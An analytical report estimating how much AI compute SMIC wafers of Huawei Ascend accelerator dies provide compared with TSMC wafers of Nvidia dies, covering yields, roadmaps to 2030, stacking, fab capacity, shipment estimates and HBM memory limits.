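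Software can matter even more. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second per chip, depending on the program that served the model. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers have often described CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI still considers it years behind. Shan and Patel, however, call Huawei's software ecosystem mature, after DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its core libraries in September 2026. Both views may be right for different users, since few companies can optimise software as well as DeepSeek.

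Patel and colleagues estimate that a CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.5 times as much power per FLOP/s as Nvidia's GB200 system, but they don't consider this a limiting factor in China, where electricity is plentiful. Power use affects the chips' running costs more than their computing output, so it doesn't justify reducing the estimate of compute per wafer further.

### A discount for useful compute

The discount should cover only the extra loss on Ascend, because Nvidia's chips also run below their peak performance. The last column of the table divides the measured ratio by the ratio calculated from the specifications.

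| Comparison | Ratio on paper | Measured ratio | Relative value of each FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C and H100, DeepSeek's test | 76% | 60% | 0.8 |
| 910C and H100, Zuo and colleagues, prefill | 76% | 90% | 1.2 |
| 950DT and B200, prefill | 18% | 37% | 2.1 |
| 950DT and B200, decode, 256 users | 18% | 36% | 2.0 |

A reasonable central assumption is that each FLOP/s on an Ascend is worth 0.8 of one on an H100, with a range from 0.6 to 1.0. The central value is based on DeepSeek's test of the 910C, the only test cited here in which a customer used the H100 as the baseline. The low end allows for lower performance at companies without expert help and in large training runs. The high end reflects the possibility that better software has closed the gap, but not Huawei's claim to have overtaken the H100.

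With this discount, a 910-series die provides about 0.30 useful H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.23 to 0.38. A 950 die provides about 0.18, with a range of 0.11 to 0.25 when the different grades are included. The 950's range is a judgement based on the 910C, because no direct test of the 950 against an H100 appears to be public.

The same discount should not apply to inference comparisons with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, because specifications would already overstate Nvidia's advantage. The B200's specifications suggest a 5.6-times lead in prefill, but DeepSeek measured a 2.7-times lead in its tests.

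## Putting the factors together: compute per wafer at SMIC and TSMC

An SMIC wafer of Huawei accelerator dies provides roughly 9 to 10 PFLOP/s of dense FP16 compute before packaging, about as much as nine or ten H100s. A TSMC wafer of H100 dies provides four to five times that. The gap is wider for Nvidia's newer chips, especially at FP4, where a wafer of Rubin dies provides almost 20 times as much as a wafer of Ascend 950 dies.

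### SMIC's wafers

A wafer holds 80 of the 666 mm² dies used in the Ascend 910B and 910C. At the middle yield estimate of 30%, 24 of them work. Each performs 376 TFLOP/s at FP16, so the wafer provides 24 × 376 TFLOP/s, or about 9.0 PFLOP/s. A yield of 20% gives 6.0 PFLOP/s, 40% gives 12.0, and the high estimate of 45% gives 13.5. Calculations that round the die's speed up to 400 TFLOP/s give 6.4, 9.6 and 12.8 PFLOP/s for yields of 20%, 30% and 40%. Even 376 TFLOP/s is slightly too high as an average, because Huawei sells some dies in slower grades.

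Compute per wafer for the 950 depends on its die size. With the 480 mm² die and 30% yield that Chan and colleagues assume, 35 of the wafer's 117 dies work. The matrix units on each die of the 32-core grade perform about 217 TFLOP/s, so the wafer provides 7.6 PFLOP/s, or 8.5 PFLOP/s including the vector units. If the die measures 400 mm², as Epoch AI estimates, the same defect density gives a 37% yield and 53 working dies, which provide 11.5 PFLOP/s. The middle estimate used below is based on 130 gross dies, halfway between the counts for the two die sizes, and a 35% yield, which give about 45 working dies and 9.9 PFLOP/s.

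The 950 therefore does not clearly improve on the 910-series at FP16, although SMIC makes it on a newer process. At FP4, which the 910-series does not support, a 950 wafer provides about 39 PFLOP/s.

Packaging losses lower these figures by about a fifth. The 24 working 910-series dies fill 12 packages, and an 80% packaging yield leaves between nine and ten working 910Cs, with a total of 7.2 PFLOP/s. At the same packaging yield, a 950 wafer supplies about 18 working packages, with a total of 7.9 PFLOP/s. That total would be 7.4 PFLOP/s at a 75% packaging yield and 8.9 PFLOP/s at 90%.

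Cambricon's wafers probably provide somewhat less compute than Huawei's. For the MLU690, 82 gross dies, a 25% yield and a rough range of 250 to 370 TFLOP/s per die give 5 to 8 PFLOP/s per wafer before packaging. The speed per die is only inferred from die area, so this mainly suggests that Cambricon's compute per wafer is in the same range as Huawei's.

### TSMC's wafers

TSMC does not publish yields for Nvidia's dies, so the TSMC figures also depend on assumptions. The calculations below assume that 70% of the dies are usable, with a range of 50% to 80%. Chan and colleagues use 70% for the A100. The low end is a little above the 44% of H100 dies that would be free of defects at the defect density TSMC reported for its 5nm process in 2020. The high end allows for a mature process and for Nvidia's practice of selling dies with some faulty cores. Applying this range to the B300 and Rubin is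 a guess, and it may be too high for Rubin, which uses a newer process.

Public die sizes for the newest chips are approximate too. Epoch AI describes Blackwell's two compute dies as reticle-sized, about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. At 850 mm² each, 60 dies fit on a wafer, but at 800 mm², 64 would fit and compute per wafer would be 7% higher. Nvidia originally named Rubin's 72-package rack NVL144 after its number of dies, so Rubin also has two dies per package. The calculations assume Rubin's dies are the same size as the B300's.

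The table gives FP16 results before packaging, with low, middle and high values in that order.

| Chip and process | Gross dies | Die yield | TFLOP/s per die | PFLOP/s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910-series, SMIC N+2 | 80 | 20%, 30%, 45% | 376 | 6.0, 9.0, 13.5 |
| Ascend 950, SMIC N+3 | 117, 130, 143 | 20%, 35%, 55% | 217 | 5.1, 9.9, 17.0 |
| Nvidia A100, TSMC 7nm | 62 | 50%, 70%, 80% | 312 | 9.7, 13.5, 15.5 |
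| Nvidia H100, TSMC 5nm family | 63 | 50%, 70%, 80% | 989 | 31, 44, 50 |
| Nvidia B300, TSMC 5nm family | 60 | 50%, 70%, 80% | 1,250 | 38, 53, 60 |

Epoch AI gives FP4 performance of 13.5 PFLOP/s for a B300 package and 35 PFLOP/s for a Rubin package. A wafer with 42 working dies would therefore provide about 284 PFLOP/s for B300 and 735 PFLOP/s for Rubin.

### The ratio between them

The next table divides the compute on a TSMC wafer by the compute on a SMIC wafer. The low end of each range in brackets divides the lowest TSMC value by the highest SMIC value, and the high end divides the highest TSMC value by the lowest SMIC value. These are outer limits, because the ratio would reach them only if both estimates were wrong in opposite directions. The eight-bit column uses INT8 for the 910-series and A100 and FP8 for the others. It assumes that the B300 runs FP8 at twice its FP16 speed and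 that Rubin runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed.

| TSMC wafer and SMIC wafer | FP16 | Eight-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and 910-series | 1.5 (0.7–2.6) | 1.5 (0.7–2.6) | neither supports it |
| H100 and 910-series | 4.8 (2.3–8.3) | 4.8 (2.3–8.3) | neither supports it |
| H100 and 950 | 4.4 (1.8–9.8) | 4.4 (1.8–9.8) | H100 lacks it |
| B300 and 950 | 5.3 (2.2–12) | 5.3 (2.2–12) | 7.2 (3.0–16) |
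| Rubin and 950 | not estimated | 19 (8–41) | 19 (8–41) |

The gap in compute per wafer differs from the more familiar gap per chip. A B300 package is 7.8 times as fast at FP4 as a 32-core 950, but a TSMC wafer has enough dies for only 30 B300s, while a SMIC wafer has enough for 65 of the 950s. If every die worked, the B300 wafer would have 3.6 times as much compute. If TSMC's yield is twice SMIC's, as assumed here, the ratio rises to 7.2, which is close to the per-chip gap only by coincidence.

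Packaging probably widens the gap a little. If Nvidia's packaging yield were 95%, against 80% for Huawei, the H100's lead over the 950 would increase from 4.4x to 5.3x. The 95% is an illustration, since Nvidia's packaging yield does not appear to be public.

Lower utilisation on Ascend chips also favours Nvidia. If each Ascend FLOP/s does 80% as much work as an H100 FLOP/s, the H100's lead before packaging is 5.5 times instead of 4.4 times. The ratios for the B300 and Rubin may overstate Nvidia's practical lead in inference, as DeepSeek's tests of the closely related B200 suggest.

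These figures count only the wafers that carry compute dies. They leave out memory wafers, interposers and the separate input/output dies. The 950 has two input/output dies per package, according to *ascend 910*, a reference page compiled from Huawei's keynotes and white paper. Including memory would change the comparison most. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. This ratio is smaller than the one for compute per logic wafer, so counting all wafers would narrow the gap if memory yields were equal. China's memory makers probably have lower yields than their Korean competitors, which would offset some of the narrowing.

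### How much comes from yield, density and design

Comparing the 910-series with the A100 best separates the effect of yield from the effect of a newer process. McGuire notes that the A100 was the last Nvidia chip made at 7nm, and TSMC, like SMIC with the 910-series, made it without EUV. If every die worked, a 910-series wafer would provide 30 PFLOP/s and an A100 wafer 19, because Huawei's newer design performs about 50% more FP16 operations per square millimetre. The A100 wafer provides more compute in practice only because TSMC's yield is higher.

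That conclusion also holds if only defect-free dies are counted. CSIS puts their share at 41.5% for the A100 in 2020 and 20% for the 910B in early 2025, which gives 8.0 and 6.0 PFLOP/s per wafer. The ratio is then 1.3 instead of 1.5.

The table splits each gap into factors that multiply to give the total. The first factor is the area of whole dies on a wafer, which slightly favours Huawei because its dies are smaller. The density factor uses the processes' theoretical densities, with TSMC's N5 standing in for the variants used for the H100 and B300. The design factor is the remainder, so it includes clock speed and power as well as the layout of the arithmetic units. The format factor covers any extra speed-up that Nvidia gets from FP4.

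| Comparison | Total | Die area on wafer | Yield | Density | Design | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and 910-series, FP16 | 1.5 | 0.96 | 2.3 | about 1 | 0.67 | none |
| H100 and 910-series, FP16 | 4.8 | 0.96 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.45 | none |
| H100 and 950, FP16 | 4.4 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | none |
| B300 and 950, FP4 | 7.2 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.35 |
| Rubin and 950, FP4 | 19 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.2, including format | in design |

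Yield is the largest single factor for the 910-series. For the 950, design matters at least as much as yield, and transistor density explains little of the gap until the comparison with Rubin. N+3 may be even closer to TSMC's 5nm process than the table assumes, since TrendForce cites a Chinese report that it performs broadly like a 5nm-class process. If the two processes were equally dense, the design factor for the H100 would rise from 2.0 to 2.4 and the total would stay the same.

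Nvidia's record suggests that Huawei could get much more compute from SMIC's existing processes through better design. An H100 wafer has 3.2 times the FP16 compute of an A100 wafer at the same yield. Greater density accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, and design and clock speed account for the remaining factor of about 2.2.

Huawei may gain less. Some of the H100's "design" gain came from TSMC's newer process, which also lets transistors switch faster for the same power. McGuire considers the 910B and 910C already among the most powerful chips ever made at 7nm and expects further gains to be increasingly hard. The 950 supports this view at FP16, where its 32-core grade is 4–20% slower per square millimetre than the 910C, depending on the die's true area. Huawei seems to have more room to improve at FP4, which runs 5.4 times as fast as FP16 on Nvidia's B300 but only four times as fast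 on the 950.

### Which input matters most

The H100's 4.4-fold lead over the 950 at FP16 depends more on SMIC's die yield than on any other input. The table shows how the lead changes when each input is varied separately.

| Input | Range | H100's lead over the 950 |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's yield on the 950 die | 20–55% | 2.8–7.8 |
| TSMC's yield on the H100 die | 50–80% | 3.2–5.1 |
| Average grade of 950 sold | 28–36 cores | 3.9–5.1 |
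| Area of the 950 die | 400–480 mm² | 4.0–4.9 |

The table understates the importance of die area because it holds yield fixed. At a fixed defect density, more 400 mm² dies than 480 mm² dies fit on a wafer and a larger share of them work, so the wafer provides about 50% more compute. Measuring the 950's die in a teardown would therefore narrow the estimate considerably, though not as much as a reliable count of working dies.

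Analysts tend to treat TSMC's yield as known, but assuming 80% instead of 50% changes every ratio of compute per wafer between SMIC and TSMC by a factor of 1.6.

### Roadmaps to 2030

Huawei updated its roadmap in September 2026. The 960 had been a single chip due at the end of 2027. According to AsiaOne, it is now two chips, the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR due in the third. The table gives speeds per package from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), with the 950's announced speeds for comparison.

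| Chip | Year | FP8, PFLOP/s | FP4, PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2027 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960PR | 2027 | 2 | 8 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 |

The 960DT's figures fit Huawei's announcement of a 960-based system. *ascend 910* lists the system with up to 4,096 chips and a total of 8 EFLOP/s (8,000 PFLOP/s) at FP8 and 16 EFLOP/s at FP4, or about 2 and 4 PFLOP/s per chip. For the 960PR, Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, also reports twice the expected FP4 speed. The 970's figures have only one source here and differ from the 2025 roadmap. Its FP8 target fell from 4 to 3.6 PFLOP/s, while its FP4 target rose from 8 to 14 PFLOP/s.

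The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says each generation will have double the compute of the last. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that Huawei promised the same in its keynote for the 970 and 980. The 970's FP8 compute would be 1.8 times the 960's, slightly less than double.

Given the new dates and speeds, older forecasts overstate Nvidia's per-chip lead over Huawei. McGuire put that lead at about five times in late 2025 and 17 times by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI gives 17.5 times for 2027, which is Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s at FP4 divided by the 950's 2 PFLOP/s. Rubin is about nine times as fast as the 960DT and just over four times as fast as the 960PR.

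Faster packages do not necessarily increase compute per wafer. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on N+3, the same process as the 950, so Huawei will probably achieve much of the doubling in package speed by using more silicon. If a 960DT contains four dies like the 950's, each package is twice as fast but a wafer supplies half as many, so compute per wafer stays the same.

Using two dies of twice the area would cut compute per wafer by more than two-thirds. If a 400 mm² die yields 35%, an 800 mm² die with the same defect density yields 12%, so a wafer would supply about eight large working dies instead of 50 small ones. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also identifies smaller dies with advanced packaging as the route to reasonable yields and large volumes.

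The 970 should have a modest gain in compute per wafer from N+4, which Epoch AI expects to be 20% denser than N+3. But the 970 is supposed to be 3.6 times as fast as the 950 at FP8, so without a better design it would need about three times as much compute silicon.

Nvidia will improve more quickly at first. Rubin has 2.6 times as much FP4 compute per wafer as the B300 if yields are equal. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra, which has apparently slipped to 2028, to be only slightly faster than Rubin, at 38 PFLOP/s, but considers anything up to twice Rubin's speed possible. The next generation, Feynman, should start shipping in 2028 on TSMC's A16 process. Epoch AI puts two stacked layers of A16 at just over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, so a single layer has about 250 million, or 12% more than Rubin's process.

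The projection below assumes that SMIC's yield on dies of the 950's size rises gradually to 55% by 2030, which is below the 67% that TSMC's early 7nm defect density implies for a 440 mm² die. It also assumes that SMIC's transistor density stays at N+4's level after 2028, because Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to make chips on anything denser than a 5nm-class process this decade. For Nvidia, the projection holds yield at 70% and assumes that design improves only enough to reach the announced or expected speeds of Rubin and Rubin Ultra. For Huawei, it holds FP8 speed per transistor constant and takes FP4 speed from the new roadmap.

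| Year | SMIC wafer | SMIC's yield | TSMC wafer | FP8 ratio | FP4 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 950 on N+3 | 35% | B300 | 5 | 7 |
| 2027 | 960PR on N+3 | 40% | Rubin | 16 | 8 |
| 2028 | 970 on N+4 | 45% | Rubin Ultra | 13 | 7 |
| 2030 | Ascend on N+4 | 55% | Feynman | 12 | 6 |

The FP4 ratio stays fairly level because the 960PR and 970 run FP4 about four times as fast as FP8, rather than twice as fast. If that extra speed needs little extra silicon, it almost doubles each wafer's FP4 compute without changing its FP8 compute. The 960DT lacks the extra FP4 speed, so its 2027 ratio is 16 in both formats. ServerNews doesn't specify whether the FP4 speeds are dense. If they are sparse, the actual gain would be half of the apparent one.

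The 2030 row is the most speculative. If SMIC's yield stayed at 35%, the ratios would be about 19 at FP8 and 10 at FP4. If Nvidia instead doubled its speed per transistor through better design, roughly as it did between the A100 and H100, the ratios would be about 24 and 12. An equal improvement by Huawei would cancel that out. SMIC could do better if it brought N+5 into production, or worse if the move to N+4 lowered its yields, as new processes often do. At FP8, though, SMIC's wafers will probably be further behind in 2030 than they are now, even if its yields improve a lot.

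### Why stacking logic adds little compute per wafer

Huawei plans to address its density problem in the long term with LogicFolding, which splits a chip's logic across two or more vertically bonded layers. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, in 2030. Huawei aims to stack layers of 5nm-class logic to match the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031.

That density is per square millimetre of the finished chip's footprint. Two full layers use twice the wafer area, so stacking them does not increase transistors per wafer. This is also true for Nvidia, so the projection counts only one layer of Feynman's density.

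Huawei's first folded phone chip shows how measuring transistor density by footprint can mislead. By Huawei's count, the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 54% more than the 155 million of its unfolded predecessor. If the second layer covers the whole footprint, the chip uses twice as much wafer area, so each square millimetre of wafer carries only 119 million transistors, 23% fewer than the predecessor. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Huawei folds only the most critical parts of the chip and the second layer may not need a full-sized die.

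Stacking can also waste good dies. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, a machine joins two whole wafers before they are cut into dies, so the plant cannot avoid pairing some good dies with bad ones. If 35% of 400 mm² dies work, only 12% of two-layer stacks have two good layers. Two wafers then yield about 17 working stacks, equivalent to 35 ordinary dies, compared with 100 working dies if they were not stacked. For an 800 mm² die with a 12% yield, Epoch AI calculates that about 1% of stacks would work, before counting bonding failures.

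Testing dies before bonding avoids most of this loss. In die-to-wafer bonding, the plant places each tested die on a good site on the other wafer. If 90% of the bonds succeed, for example, compute per wafer falls by only 10%. However, Epoch AI says LogicFolding depends most on wafer-to-wafer bonders. If so, SMIC's yield would have to rise a long way before stacking large accelerator dies made sense.

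Folding has some benefits for compute per wafer. Signals travel shorter distances between layers, and the chip needs fewer of the buffers that boost signals along long wires, which saves area and power. Huawei reports a 13% higher peak clock speed for the folded phone chip. A similar gain on an accelerator would roughly offset the effect of the 10% bonding loss above on compute per wafer. Huawei also reports a 41% cut in power, but only when the chip runs at a lower speed and voltage, so an accelerator could not get both gains in full.

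Making the layers on different processes is more promising. AMD's MI450X accelerator, for example, stacks a die from TSMC's 2nm process on one from its 3nm process. If Huawei moved cache memory or input/output circuits from the compute die to a second layer made on one of SMIC's older processes, it could fit more arithmetic units, and therefore more compute, on each N+3 or N+4 wafer, although the total wafer area per chip would not fall.

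## What production and shipment counts imply

Production counts cannot determine SMIC's yield, because Huawei could have built every accelerator it shipped in 2024 and 2025 from dies that TSMC made. They are more useful for finding what limits output. In 2026 the limit is probably the supply of high-bandwidth memory rather than SMIC's wafers, although if the lowest estimates of wafer capacity are right, the wafers would be enough for only slightly more accelerators than the memory would.

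### How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

| Source | Coverage | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, October 2025 | 7nm and below | 22,000 in 2025; 42,000 in 2026 |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | all of China, 7nm and possibly 5nm level | under 20,000; target of 100,000 within one to two years |

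The highest figures come from SemiAnalysis, and Patel and colleagues call their estimate conservative. Morgan Stanley's figures are reported in *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025), and Nikkei's in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). TrendForce doesn't say whether Nikkei's figures are monthly, but they make little sense otherwise.

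Timing explains part of the disagreement. SemiAnalysis gives a year-end rate, which is higher than the year's average when a fab is expanding. Nikkei describes output, which lags behind the number of wafers a fab starts. *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (Tom's Hardware) cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about six months to finish an advanced wafer, roughly twice as long as TSMC's 7nm fabs take. Wafers that left SMIC in February 2026 would then have been started around August 2025. If monthly capacity was growing by 20,000 wafers a year, as Morgan Stanley forecast, the delay alone would account for a difference of 10,000 wafers a month.

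The rest of the gap may exist because some installed machines are not yet part of working production lines. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes a report that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025, helped by equipment it had bought from two other Chinese firms. A target based on equipment purchases can easily exceed actual production if parts are missing or yields are too poor to justify running the line. A range of 20,000 to 45,000 a month seems fair for wafers actually started in early 2026.

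Nikkei's sources also mention a target of another 500,000 wafers by 2030. According to heise, TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, so the target is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

### Phone chips and other fabs

Accelerators share SMIC's 7nm-class capacity with Huawei's phone processors. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share because phone chips, which have smaller dies, made better business sense. SMIC and Huawei can change the split. They had earlier cut phone production in favour of AI accelerators when 7nm wafers ran short, according to a Reuters report described in heise's *Chinese chips*.

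SMIC's revenue gives a rough upper limit on how many N+2 and N+3 wafers it makes for phones. Smartphones brought in 17% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026), or about $510 million of a total near $3 billion. Even if all of that paid for N+2 and N+3 wafers, at Morgan Stanley's assumed price of $9,000 to $12,000 each, it would buy only 14,000 to 19,000 wafers a month. The real number must be lower because SMIC also makes older, cheaper chips for phones.

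Counting phones gives a similar estimate. A wafer holds about 459 dies the size of the Kirin 9020, of which 344 work at a 75% yield. Ten million phones a year therefore require about 2,400 wafers a month. Epoch AI says only that Huawei ships tens of millions of phones. Forty million phones a year, for example, would require just under 10,000 wafers a month.

Advanced wafers could also come from fabs other than SMIC's. Hua Hong's 7nm line, set up with Huawei's involvement, should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the Chinese designer Biren plans to use it, according to heise. Huawei is also building its own fabs. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and Patel and colleagues cited reports that its fabs could together out-produce SMIC in 2026. That now looks much too optimistic. In February 2026 Nikkei's sources still described PengXinWei, one of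 the main Huawei-linked firms, as a base for research and pilot production, according to TrendForce. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still only aiming to make chips more advanced than 10nm.

### Estimates of chip output

The published estimates of output count different things, which makes them look further apart than they are.

| Source | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | AI chips made in China |
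| JP Morgan | 2025 | 600,000–650,000 | Huawei dies from Chinese fabs, in units of 700 mm² |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend chips, including those with TSMC dies |
| JP Morgan | 2026 | 800,000–850,000 | as for 2025 |
| McGuire, median and high scenarios | 2026 | 1 million and 2 million | Huawei AI chips |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend chips |

The Commerce Department has not published a method for its figure of 200,000. The figure may be compatible with SemiAnalysis's 805,000, with which it is usually compared, although Patel and colleagues call it significantly off the mark. JP Morgan's count of dies from Chinese fabs would be enough for 300,000 to 325,000 two-die 910Cs, of which 225,000 to 260,000 would survive packaging at the 75–80% yields reported for that chip. If the department was counting only chips with Chinese-made dies, its figure is close to the one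 implied by JP Morgan's count, and chips with TSMC-made dies account for much of the difference from 805,000.

Tom's Hardware suggests that JP Morgan's die count should be close to the number of finished accelerators. That holds for the single-die 910B but not for the 910C, which made up most of Huawei's 2025 output. JP Morgan also counts dies when their wafer enters the fab. Processing then takes six months and packaging two, so many dies in its 2025 total would have become chips in 2026.

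McGuire's production figures are assumptions chosen to test an argument. In his median scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. His high scenario doubles each number, but Huawei still produces only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027.

McGuire misstates SemiAnalysis's estimates in two ways when he sets up those scenarios. He writes that SMIC could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, but that a memory shortage would limit finished chips to 200,000–300,000. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for one million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which is 1.5 million chips but nearly 2.5 million dies. Their figure of 250,000–300,000 chips is for 2026 and covers only what Chinese-made memory could support. For 2025 they forecast 805,000 chips. McGuire describes his high scenario for 2025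 as double the highest public estimate, but it only matches an estimate SemiAnalysis had published three months earlier. His conclusion about Nvidia's lead still stands because it also holds in the high scenario, but that scenario is a weaker test than he presents it as.

SemiAnalysis's article states that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of Ascend dies per month, but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million gross dies, so the figure must be per year. Tom's Hardware also reports that SemiAnalysis forecast more than five million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026, using half of SMIC's advanced capacity at a yield below 50%. If that capacity is 60,000 wafers a month, half of it would supply 7.2 million gross dies in a quarter, so five million good dies would require a yield of about 70%.

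Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on the memory available for each chip. It expects 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs, which together provide 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, which provide 23 million. Huawei's share is under 4%, and at most 6% at the edges of the uncertainty ranges. The total of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's shipment plans, which supports the chip count but not the mix. The compute estimate may be slightly high, because Epoch AI gives every 950 the announced top speed. If the average chip is the 32-core grade, the total is closer to 800,000 H100-equivalents.

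### From wafers to shipments

Morgan Stanley's assumptions for 2025, as Zafar reports them, are complete enough to calculate how many working dies SMIC should have made:

7,000 wafers a month × 12 months × 78 dies × 30% yield ≈ 2.0 million dies

Two million dies would make about 980,000 910Cs, or 790,000 after packaging losses of 20%. That is close to the 805,000 Ascends in SemiAnalysis's forecast, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the 30% yield, because Huawei was also drawing on its stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies.

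According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and was forecast to ship 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 other Ascends, presumably 910Bs, in 2025. Together these chips contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. TSMC delivered enough dies to cover all of them, so SMIC may have supplied none.

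SMIC probably did supply some dies, since SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to last into 2026. The next table shows how SMIC's contribution depends on the number of TSMC dies Huawei still had at the end of 2025. The last column divides that contribution by the 6.6 million gross dies that Morgan Stanley's figure of 84,000 wafers would hold.

| TSMC dies left at the end of 2025 | SMIC dies used in 2024 and 2025 | Share of SMIC's gross dies |
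|---|---|---|
| almost none | none | 0% |
| 0.5 million | 0.1–0.4 million | 1–6% |
| 1 million | 0.6–0.9 million | 8–13% |

The percentages in the last column are only lower limits on SMIC's yield, because shipments exclude working dies in storage. Every reported yield is above these limits, so the comparison cannot distinguish a yield of 15% from one of 50%.

Morgan Stanley's own revenue forecast suggests that many of the two million dies would not have become chips that year. Zafar gives the 2025 forecast as 58.5 million yuan, which should be billion, since Longport reports 94 and 136 billion yuan for 2026 and 2027 in the same series. Longport describes these figures as revenue for the whole Chinese AI processor market. At 50,000 yuan per 910B, 58.5 billion yuan would buy only about 1.2 million chips from all suppliers. The 30% yield was also a year-end figure, so the 2025 average was probably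 lower.

Production estimates would be more informative than shipments if analysts agreed on them, but they differ by a factor of four. The table shows how many wafers a month SMIC would have needed in 2025 to make the number of dies each analyst estimated, with JP Morgan's count converted to 666 mm² dies.

| Estimate of SMIC's Ascend dies, 2025 | At 20% yield | At 30% yield | At 45% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
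| JP Morgan, about 0.66 million | 3,500 | 2,300 | 1,600 |
| Morgan Stanley's inputs, 2.0 million | 10,500 | 7,000 | 4,700 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2.5 million | 13,400 | 8,900 | 5,900 |

Any of these wafer counts would fit within even the lowest capacity estimate, so capacity doesn't rule out any combination of die count and yield. A low die count may result from poor yield or just from SMIC giving Ascend few wafers.

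Shipments of the Ascend 950, which can't contain TSMC's old dies, will be a better test of SMIC's yield. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.07 million 950s would require about 2.7 million working dies if a fifth of packages fail. To make them, SMIC would need roughly 9,500 wafers a month at the low yield estimate for N+3, 4,900 at the middle estimate and 2,800 at the high one. Knowing the number of Ascend wafers made on N+3 to within one or two thousand a month could therefore narrow the range of yield estimates considerably, but current estimates of total advanced capacity differ by tens of thousands of wafers a month.

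### Why memory limits output in 2026

Until recently Chinese companies could make almost no HBM and relied on their stockpile of about 13 million foreign stacks. Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of these directly to Samsung, which shipped seven million between 2 December 2024, when the US announced controls, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance. Some HBM arrived later inside non-functional chips, from which the buyers could recover it.

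SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough advanced capacity by the end of 2025, but expected foreign memory to run out at about the same time. As evidence that Beijing also saw memory as the constraint, it notes that Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax controls on HBM, but not on lithography tools or access to TSMC. The request suggests this, but the negotiators may also have chosen it because they thought Washington was more likely to agree.

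Epoch AI expects the stockpile to last somewhat longer. Its calculation goes as follows:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It made about 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025, with four stacks each. At a packaging yield of 80%, these used 1.5 million stacks.
3. It made about 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each, which used 6.1 million.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs in 2026, after packaging losses.

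Epoch AI then adds 150,000 910Cs, assuming that smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. It infers the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls the estimate speculative. The result depends just as much on Huawei's share of the stockpile. If that share were 70% instead of 80%, the stockpile would support 150,000 chips in 2026, and at 90% it would support 410,000.

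Domestic HBM production was expected to replace the stockpile. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Even the lower figure assumes that no package fails. Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It treats these as year-end rates and allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. Together, these two assumptions cut its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four. Its final estimate is 240,000 950DTs using memory from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker.

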